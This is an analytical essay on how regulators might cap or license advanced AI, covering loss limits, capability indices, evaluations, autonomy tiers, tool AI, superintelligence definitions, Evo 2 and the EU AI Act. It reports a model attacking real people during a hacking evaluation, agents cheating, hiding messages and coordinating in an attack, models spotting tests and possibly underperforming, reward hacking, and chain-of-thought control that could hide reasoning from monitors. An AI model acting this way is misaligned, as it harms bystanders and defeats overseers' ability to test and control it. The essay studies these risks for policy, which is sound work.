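| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

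Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so a reader can compare losses within a company but not between the two.

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower in capability. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss shows roughly the least a model can do, but not the most. A model with a very low loss is probably capable, but one with a higher loss may be capable too. This is a problem for a dividing line, because a regulator who allows a model needs to know that it is not too capable.

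Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4 in 2023 would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025. Over the same period, the best score on the public index began to rise much faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

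The recent Claude models support Pachocki's case better. From Fable 5 to the November model, loss and capability mostly improved together, with the small exception that the August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. Loss seems to separate generations fairly well when training methods stay much the same. It seems to fail when a company adds a powerful new method after pretraining, which could happen again.

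In the other direction, OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since February, but the composite capability indices have not accelerated to match. METR suggested on 5 December that the gap might arise because models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis. Nobody yet has a reliable way to convert a change in loss into a change in ability.

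### Dividing by the number of tokens

Comparing companies raises a more mechanical problem. Loss is an average per token, and each company chooses how to cut text into tokens.

Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats (a nat is the unit of −ln *p*). The first company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, so its model's loss per token is 200 ÷ 250 = 0.80. The second company's software splits it into 320 shorter tokens, so its model's loss per token is 200 ÷ 320 = 0.625. A rule against models with a loss below 0.70 per token would forbid the second model and allow the first, only because the second company's software uses shorter tokens.

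This worry applies to existing models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the line. Several OpenAI employees replied, correctly, that adjusting for this is not hard. If the passage has 1,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.20 nats per character, so a per-character limit would treat them alike.

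The companies would also have to use the same test text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, think a third party could put together a shared set fairly easily. But the text would need protection from cheating. Under a loss limit, a developer benefits from a worse score and could get one by leaving anything that resembles the test out of its training data, whereas the usual fear with benchmarks is that a developer trains on the answers to get a better score.

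Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. Loss can never reach zero because no model can predict some text, such as a random password in a code file. If the floor on OpenAI's test were 0.60, a model going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove 13%. Equal steps in loss may therefore be very unequal steps in ability, and negotiators choosing between 0.70 and 0.68 would not know how large a difference in ability was at stake.

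### Making a good model look worse

Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could raise its measured loss without making a worse product. Engineers normally make smaller weight adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could shrink the adjustments less and use reinforcement learning to make up the difference later. They could also train the model partly on some other objective, or let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. None of this would hurt sales much, because customers do not pay for low loss. By contrast, a company that wanted to lower its score on a broad capability index would have to sell a worse model or lie about it, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

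Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming the measure, in which a company builds an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives every fragment containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. That trick would be easy to spot, but they expect subtler versions. They propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, then briefly train the model further to see whether the loss drops suspiciously fast. They also acknowledge that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have honest reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would change what its loss measures.

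How serious this is remains disputed. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed about deliberate sabotage on a known test set, but thought most other plausible metrics would be easier to distort. At present, competition would deter some of this manipulation, since companies want strong pretrained models. Under a binding cap, it would instead push them to make their models appear weaker than they are.

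### A push towards reinforcement learning

If a regime limited only pretraining, companies would shift their effort to later stages of training. Kaplan expects them to take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply very heavy reinforcement learning, perhaps adding ordinary text prediction to that stage, where the limit would not count it. Kaplan considers this the more dangerous route. In reinforcement learning, a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score instead of doing the task as intended. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and Kaplan links faulty ones to some of the recent incidents.

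The evidence includes an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour:

- Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19
- Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10
- Opus 5.5 scored 2.79
- Fable 5.2 scored 2.67

Across four models from one company, the stronger the pretrained model, the better it behaved. This is weak evidence for a general rule, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved better.

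OpenAI's side also has a reasonable case. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes this but answers that the models used as monitors improve as well. Anthropic has also slowed its own pretraining, with Amodei announcing on 30 November a delay of at least six weeks for its next frontier model. The words "and other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal also leave room for a limit on what happens after pretraining, and Kaplan's objection is mainly a reason to include one.

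Larsen and colleagues also worry about what happens when the limit ends, because researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods during the pause without using them in large runs. These methods could leak to a rival or be stolen, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. They would prefer to limit the research as well. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something smarter despite the cap.

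Still, they conclude that even a simple version, in which companies train no model to a lower loss for a few months, would be "good, but less good" than other ways of pacing. It would gain time, and companies could amend the standard as its flaws appeared. This seems fair for a voluntary slowdown between a few companies. A treaty would be harder to amend, and a signatory that found a way around the loss limit would have less reason to disclose it.

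### One score from many tests

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the model's general capability after post-training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results on models that outsiders cannot access.

For general capability, Kaplan suggests a composite index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each test a difficulty *b*. In its simplest form, the chance that the model answers correctly is:

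P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the published results. Models need not all take the same tests, provided the tests they take overlap enough to connect them.

An index of this kind measures progress from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan wants. It would be a slightly odd choice for Anthropic if the company were acting out of self-interest, because its Fable 5.2 scores higher (179.4) than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4), so a cap would affect Anthropic first. The comparison is rough, though, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one.

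One problem with using an index as a legal limit is imprecision. On the public version, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is almost 7 points wide, as large as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's best unreleased model. If Anthropic's version is similarly uncertain, a regulator could not be sure which side of the line a new generation of models fell on.

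The hardest tests are also becoming too easy to distinguish the strongest models. In the formula, a model 4 units above a test's difficulty gets 98% of the questions right, and one 6 units above gets 99.8%, so the test barely separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. None of these tests can mark a threshold for a stronger successor. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Developers' safety policies rely on showing that a model's abilities are below a dangerous level. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that benchmarks may soon be unable to show this, and suggests using unsolved problems.

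An index also doesn't show what a model would do with its abilities, or which of them are dangerous. Two models could both score 170, one for its skill in contract law and the other for its skill in virology, and a regulator would need separate tests to tell them apart.

### How a test becomes a threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a particular harm. The tester works out the steps someone would need to take to cause it, picks those that currently stop most people, and builds a safe stand-in for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such a test for biological weapons, in which novices carry out a simulation of the core steps, some with access to a model and some without. The result is the difference in success rate between the two groups.

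In a hypothetical test, 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 15 of another 50 succeed with its help, an increase of 20 percentage points. If the regulator had already set the limit at 25 points, the model would pass. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35 points, so the true effect could easily be above the limit. Testing ten times as many people would narrow the interval to roughly 15 to 25 points, but it would cost much more and take longer, and the tester would need to repeat it for every harm on the list.

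The trial does not show where the limit should be. Somebody has to decide how many more people may become able to make a weapon before that risk outweighs the model's benefits, and judge how far success in a simulation predicts success in reality. It is important to set the limit in advance, because a company that has already spent a lot of money on a finished model will be tempted to judge 26 points acceptable.

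Many developers already set such thresholds in their safety frameworks. The thresholds are capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer can usually still sell a model that crosses a threshold if it adds stronger safeguards, so the threshold works like a licence condition. To make the threshold a cap, states would have to forbid the capability even in a well-guarded model. That might outlaw some general models now on sale, whose developers added safeguards because they could not rule out the capability.

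### The model already exists

A developer can measure loss from the first day of pretraining, but can detect a fully developed capability only once the model has it. By then thieves can steal the weights, and the developer may already be using the model for its own research. Testing saved copies during training helps a little, but a capability may appear between one copy and the next.

The test can be dangerous too. In July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was evaluating the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, the model attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to plant malicious code in software that other people use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the attack's targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. A rule that permits training and checks for danger afterwards therefore relies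 on the developer and the tester being able to contain whatever they find.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

A model that completes a dangerous task under fair conditions is capable of it, but one that fails may only have failed that time. If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has a 37% chance of failing all of a hundred test runs. A determined user who tries 500 times has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

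Measured capability also depends on how hard testers work to bring an ability out, which researchers call elicitation. The same weights do better with good instructions, a web browser, a program that lets the model retry failed steps, or more time to reason. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* made two forecasts for each of three benchmarks, one with little elicitation and one with a lot. Refusals can also hide an ability. In 2024 the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that outside testers with shallow access might miss dangerous capabilities that users, with far more time and better techniques, would later find.

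A cap would make all this worse, because a developer whose model might be forbidden has little reason to test it well, which is a strong argument for having outsiders do the testing. But even vigorous testing can mislead, because high benchmark scores sometimes overstate practical usefulness. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular coding test. A cap based on such a score might forbid a model that is less useful, and less dangerous, than it looks.

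### Tools and training that come later

Even a good test result goes out of date. If someone writes better software for running the model as an agent, or gives it ten times as much compute to think with, it can do things it could not do when the regulator tested it. Fine-tuning can have the same effect with little work. METR trained four reasoning models on small sets of examples in which they followed instructions about how to write their chain of thought. On different tasks, their average ability to control what they wrote then roughly tripled, from 2.9% to 8.8%. This ability matters because a model that controls its written reasoning can hide things from a monitor.

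A regulator can manage some of this with a licence. The licence could cover a model together with its tools and require the developer to repeat the tests after any major change. The regulator could also set the limit well below the dangerous level to allow for improvements. How far below depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which also matters a great deal when the regulator decides what applicants must prove. If the weights are openly published, however, the regulator can't revisit its decision later, so it has to guess in advance what the most skilled users will get the model to do over the years it remains in circulation.

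### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. AISI has found that models often consider whether they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a figure that 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports.

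An alignment evaluation examines what a model chooses to do, for example whether it will break a rule when nobody seems to be watching. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone, so the 96% figure weakens any evidence of good behaviour from such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated.

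Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, and the AISI finding is less informative about them. A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it. Even if it does believe it, it may still do its best, as many students do in exams, unless it has some reason to hold back.

In the July incident, suspicion seems to have had the opposite effect. Järviniemi and colleagues re-created the evaluation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated, and then went ahead with the attack. A tester measuring only hacking ability would not have underestimated the model's ability. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think that nothing is real.

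A dividing line that shelves any model with too high a score still gives some models a motive to underperform, such as a model with the goal of being released or one that has learned to please its developer. The model would also have to recognize when to underperform, and models are getting better at this. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) used AI investigators to explore 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. It found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap. This might be harmless if models behave well in alignment evaluations and try hard in capability evaluations, but it would be a serious problem if they learned which capability tests decide whether they may be released.

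Evaluators can check whether a model is holding back by fine-tuning it on the task before they test it. A model that lacks a skill usually needs a lot of training to acquire it, whereas one that is holding back may improve after a few examples. The method can fail, and it requires access to train the model, which outside testers have often lacked.

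## Can a licence allow narrow AI and forbid general AI?

Capability tests are hard in large part because general models do so many things that no tester can check them all. A program that only marks tumours on scans cannot plan a cyberattack, and a regulator can be confident of that without testing its capabilities. Some proposals therefore sort AI by kind. Narrow systems would get a licence fairly easily, while systems that are general, highly capable and able to act on their own would face a cap or a licence that few developers could obtain.

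European law already has a rough test of generality. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that took that much compute but can only transcribe speech does not count. The test determines which developers must document their models, so a mistake mostly affects who has to do paperwork. Under a cap, the same mistake could lead regulators to ban a useful product or allow a dangerous one.

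### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

A detailed scheme of this kind comes from Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the most acute dangers arise where high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence meet. A system with only one or two of these properties can still do harm, but he thinks regulators could manage it. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define each property and give examples:

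- Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 does not.
- Generality is strong if a system handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
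- Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

Aguirre uses AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that is strong in all three. The more strong properties a system has, the higher its tier:

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
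|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; perhaps an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus controls such as a permanent off-switch |
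| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap |

Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, recommends tiers of the same sort and compares them to the five-tier US classification of drugs.

The three properties alone do not forbid anything in this scheme. A company that wanted to build AGI could apply for permission, although it would struggle to guarantee that the result was safe. The outright prohibition depends on compute.

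### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep the Future Human, proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute that goes into a model's output and a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed at which an AI system runs. States could adjust both starting values. The cap on total compute was higher than the amount used to train any model by early 2025. It is a thousand times the prohibited level in MIRI's draft agreement, so it would restrict far less of today's AI industry.

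His way of counting is stricter than California's or New York's because the total for a distilled model includes the compute used to train its teacher. This closes the distillation loophole, at least in principle. A student that took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train from a 10^25 FLOP teacher would count as 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

The speed cap equals the full output of about 100,000 H100 chips. Aguirre believes the two caps together could probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but he accepts that some powerful and dangerous systems might still get through.

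By a rough calculation, the cap of 10^20 FLOP per second would let half a million AI agents work together as one system. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so an agent that uses a model with a trillion active parameters and writes 100 tokens a second needs 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On the same assumptions, a thousand agents need 2 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which is one five-hundredth of the cap and below the 10^18 at which Aguirre would require developers to report.

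The caps are therefore a last line of defence, and the regime relies mainly on the tiers. Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would begin with liability. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm those systems cause, even if they were not at fault. Executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used at most a tenth of the compute the caps allow.

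Aguirre hopes that companies would then decline to build AGI until they could make it trustworthy. Liability is a good deterrent against accidents that a company can pay for, but a much weaker one against the loss of control that Aguirre fears most, because afterwards there might be no working court to hear the claim.

### Where existing systems fall

The tumour-marking model may match radiologists at its one task, but it would fall in RT-1 because it is narrow and takes no actions. Nobody needs permission to train an RT-1 model, and the requirements for deploying one depend on how it is used.

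The appendixes list MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. Its developer would have to register it before training and submit it to an audit, while GPT-4, listed as strong only in generality, would need no registration. This result is odd, because few people would call MuZero the riskier of the two. Generality is a matter of degree, and regulators could reasonably disagree about how much of it counts as strong.

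General models now on sale almost certainly belong in RT-3, because they handle a wide range of tasks, match experts at many of them, and can work for hours as agents. In early 2025, Aguirre could still write that people made the key decisions in most AI systems, but agents have since become ordinary products. The scheme would once have put the leading models in the middle tiers. It would now require the strictest licence for nearly all of them, and for the unreleased successors that do AI research inside AI companies.

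### Tools, services and Scientist AI

If AGI is too risky to license, developers need something else to build, and Aguirre proposes tool AI. The idea goes back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted tools with agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car.

Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* counts several kinds of system as tools, including narrow systems such as AlphaGo, "oracles" that know a great deal but only answer questions, and general systems that are no better than people. Aguirre does not think tools are automatically safe. He compares tool AI to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. People would have to make the important decisions. If a system did act by itself, its developer would have to state the probability of failure and justify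 that number.

He expects people to lose surprisingly little, because a biologist with excellent tools can do much of what an artificial biologist could. Cures would take longer, which he acknowledges is a real drawback.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Many separate services would each do a limited task with a fixed budget and deadline, replacing a single system that does everything. To design a bridge, one service might propose structures, another might simulate the loads and another might look for mistakes, and an engineer would choose among the results. Some services could build new ones. Abilities could then rise well above the human level without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own, and a regulator could license each service separately.

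The Hugging Face attack gives some reason for caution about this. The agents had a limited assignment, but according to Axios they hacked the company to find the answers and tried to hide their cheating and coordination. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, adds that they exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. However, these were general agents given a narrow task, not the kind of service Drexler had in mind. A service that can only simulate loads on a bridge seems unlikely to coordinate with others in an attack like this. A licensing body would therefore need to check what each service can do as well as what its operator has asked it to do.

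Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, and his colleagues went further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but has no goals in it. One part would propose theories to account for the data, and another would answer questions by weighing all the theories, in proportion to how well the evidence supports each. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent, by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm:

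P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose three theories fit the data, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Under these theories, the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1%, 1% and 40% respectively. Weighted by the theories' probabilities, the overall chance is 0.0007 + 0.002 + 0.04, or about 4.3%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action, but an agent that relied only on the most probable theory would go ahead, because under that theory the action is nearly harmless.

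No one knows whether such a system can be built at the scale of today's best models. Its estimates would also be only as accurate as its theories, and they would leave out any danger that none of those theories included.

### Turning a tool into an agent

A short program can turn a system that only gives advice into one that acts. The program gives the model a goal and prompts it for the next step. It carries out that step, perhaps by running a command or sending an email, then feeds the result back and prompts the model again. The loop continues until the model's output indicates success. In March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, a free program called AutoGPT did this with no change to the model's weights. The same method would work on an oracle, and in principle on a Scientist AI, if someone asked it which action would best achieve a goal.

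The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition would push developers to build AI that acts on its own. A person who has to approve every step slows the system down, and a system that chooses its own actions can learn more from them. His prediction has largely come true, since developers now train their general models to work as agents.

Defenders of tool AI can point out that AutoGPT worked badly, often repeating itself or losing track of its goal, and that models became dependable agents only after developers had trained them for that role. A regulator could therefore license general models but forbid training them for long independent tasks. This ban would have some effect on companies that keep their weights secret, but much less on open models, because anyone with the weights could add the training.

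A guardrail has the same limitation. A company that offers an oracle only through its own website can check each proposed action and block users who seem to be running a loop, but someone with a copy of the weights can delete the check.

The remaining reply is to write the possibility of wrapping into the legal definition, as Aguirre does. In his appendixes, autonomy is strong if people can easily make the system act, and a system counts as passive only if it stays that way "even under modest modification". This answers the objection, but hardly any highly capable general model would then count as passive, because a programmer could probably, in an afternoon, wrap any model that is good at planning and writing code. The class of smart but passive oracles, which Aguirre wants to keep, would be nearly empty. Narrow systems and weak general ones would still qualify as tools, and sorting by kind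 works best for these systems.

### "Match", "exceed" and "most"

Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence have to define it, and small changes in wording make a large difference to which systems are banned. The definition used for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accompanied their announcement on 3 September 2026 and covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release issued with it used theAI threshold "surpass human intelligence". According to Stan, the bill itself, which followed on 23 September, requires that an AI system beat human performance in most domains or tasks to count as superintelligence.

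Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* alongside their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) by what it could do to people. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 has no formal definition, but its preamble describes AI that would outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In Britain, the private member's bill described by Pinsent Masons makes no comparison with human ability.

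| Text | Compared with people, the AI must | In how many areas | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by Sanders and Casar | Match or exceed them | A broad range | Or be able to disempower humanity |
| US bill, as described by Stan | Beat them | Most | Or be able to destroy or disempower humanity |
| Draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It | Be "sufficiently superhuman" | Not stated | Enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction |
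| October 2025 statement | Significantly outperform all of them | Essentially all | None |
| UK bill, as described by Pinsent Masons | No comparison | None | Be able to seriously damage UK security by subverting or displacing the authorities |

A rule's wording can decide whether a model is banned. Suppose a regulator lists 200 cognitive tasks, and a model beats human experts at 90, equals them at 40 and does worse at 70. The summary's wording would ban the model because it matches or exceeds experts at 130 tasks, or 65%, which is surely a broad range. A rule against models that beat experts at "most" tasks would not ban it, since it beats them at only 45%.

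If the regulator then adds 50 programming tasks and the model beats the experts at all of them, its share rises to 140 out of 250, or 56%, and the same model becomes illegal. The result depends just as much on which people the model is compared with. If it beats the average adult at 150 of the original 200 tasks, its share is 75%, and it is illegal even without the added tasks. The summary does not say whether to compare the AI with ordinary people, experts or the best person in each field. The October 2025 statement refers to AI that outperforms all humans, so the comparison there is with the best person in each field.

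Models already on sale would very probably meet the summary's test. Aguirre's appendixes list o3, a 2025 model, as an example of strong intelligence, which for a general model means matching experts "across a broad range of tasks". The summary uses almost the same words. Newer models are much stronger, as GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores in advanced mathematics and hacking suggest. The summary also covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach this level.

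The answer is less clear under the bill's wording because there is no agreed list of domains from which to count a majority. Schlangen's complaint in Reason that the bill would criminalise today's AI is therefore a fair criticism of the summary, but harder to sustain against the bill's main definition. Press reports shortened that definition in different ways. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) refers to AI that exceeds human cognition "across domains", while Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, mentions no breadth at all. Both omit the word "most", which may determine whether current products are legal.

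A different part of the bill could still affect them. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Several developers have been unable to rule out that their own models could help design such weapons, and almost any chatbot can deceive someone if a user tells it to play a part. Read literally, the ban would cover most general models. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign that the new department would watch for. If the characteristics only trigger closer monitoring, the provision is far milder. Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI, so its sponsors would need to settle whether they intend a ban or closer monitoring.

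### Definitions based on catastrophe

A definition based on whether AI could destroy or disempower humanity avoids counting tasks and is closer to what people fear. But nobody can safely test whether a model meets it, and experts would disagree about any model that came close. The summary by Sanders and Casar also included "undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment, which a hostile prosecutor might stretch to cover a very effective propaganda tool.

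The draft treaty avoids this problem by presuming that any AI development that breaks the training limits without the treaty agency's authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence. No court or inspector has to decide whether the model could destroy humanity. The compute limits therefore make the definition enforceable. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a number for much the same reason as Aguirre, who wants prohibitions to be "as crisp as possible" and accepts more judgement in the rules for systems that people may build.

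The UK bill has no such backstop in the wording that Pinsent Masons quotes, and private members' bills like it rarely become law. The bill's approach does have one advantage over a comparison with human ability, which is that it could apply to a narrow system, such as a program that can only break into government networks.

### Narrow models that design biology

The division between narrow and general AI treats narrowness as a sign of safety. Biological design models are the clearest exception. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released with public weights in 2025, can estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease and propose new DNA sequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes it as general-purpose, but Aguirre lists the comparable AlphaFold among systems that lack strong generality. Under his tiers, Evo 2 would probably need no permission to train.

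A compute limit would treat it very differently. The largest version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them one letter of DNA. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than twice the 10^24 FLOP at which both MIRI's draft agreement and the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* prohibit training. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, took about 10^23 FLOP to train and would need approval.

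Neither draft automatically exempts specialised models. In the book's treaty, an exception for a use such as medical technology requires a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council (ten votes if all members take part), and the agency's director-general must also consider the activity safe. The exception appears to be written for harmless specialised systems, but the council and director-general could also have to use it to decide one of the hardest cases in the field, Evo 2. Its developers could argue that a model that identifies harmful mutations is medical technology, and opponents could reply that it also designs genomes.

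Because Evo 2 already exists, only the post-training limit would apply to further work on it, and a run below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. For a model of this size, that limit allows training on about 42 billion more letters of DNA, far more than a small fine-tuning project needs.

It is uncertain how dangerous this is. Bernie Sanders's Senate office warned that people had already used AI to create new viruses, and that this showed AI could help develop bioweapons. In the best-known case, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models in 2025 to design viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked, which shows that a narrow model can design a working genome. These viruses do not infect people, and the project needed skilled biologists and a laboratory, so it is some distance from a weapon.

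The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. James Black and colleagues tested that safeguard in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) by fine-tuning the model on 110 viruses that infect humans. This partly reversed the safeguard. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, but it was still poor at recognising mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

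In a footnote to Keep the Future Human's chapter on how to avoid building AGI, Aguirre suggests that an expert virology AI should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The revoked American executive order on AI similarly set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the threshold for other models. Evo 2's training compute was about 22 times the biological threshold.

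A lower threshold for biology would still miss small models in other fields. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, reported that a model they normally used to find safe medicines had generated 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of them, and making such a molecule is much harder than identifying it. But the model was narrow and passive, and far below any compute threshold. To cover it, a regulator would have to add chemistry to the list of dangerous subjects and find a way to distinguish searches for toxic molecules from the ordinary drug discovery the software was built for.

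## Can the line be drawn by what a system is used for?

The drug-discovery model needed only a different goal to search for poisons instead of medicines. Its compute, general ability and breadth were the same in both searches. A regulator might therefore do better to judge a system by how people use it, allowing the search for medicines but forbidding the search for poisons.

### The European list of uses

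Most of the European Union's AI Act regulates systems by what they are used for. According to *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research briefing for legislators, the rules depend on the risks a system poses. The law forbids some practices, imposes duties on "high-risk" uses, requires transparency about others and leaves the rest alone.

The Act now forbids ten practices, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. They include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, building face databases by scraping images from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. None of the ten bans depends on how powerful the AI is. A government could break the social scoring ban with very simple AI, while a superintelligent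 system that only wrote poetry would break none of them. The list therefore overlaps very little with what supporters of a cap want to forbid.

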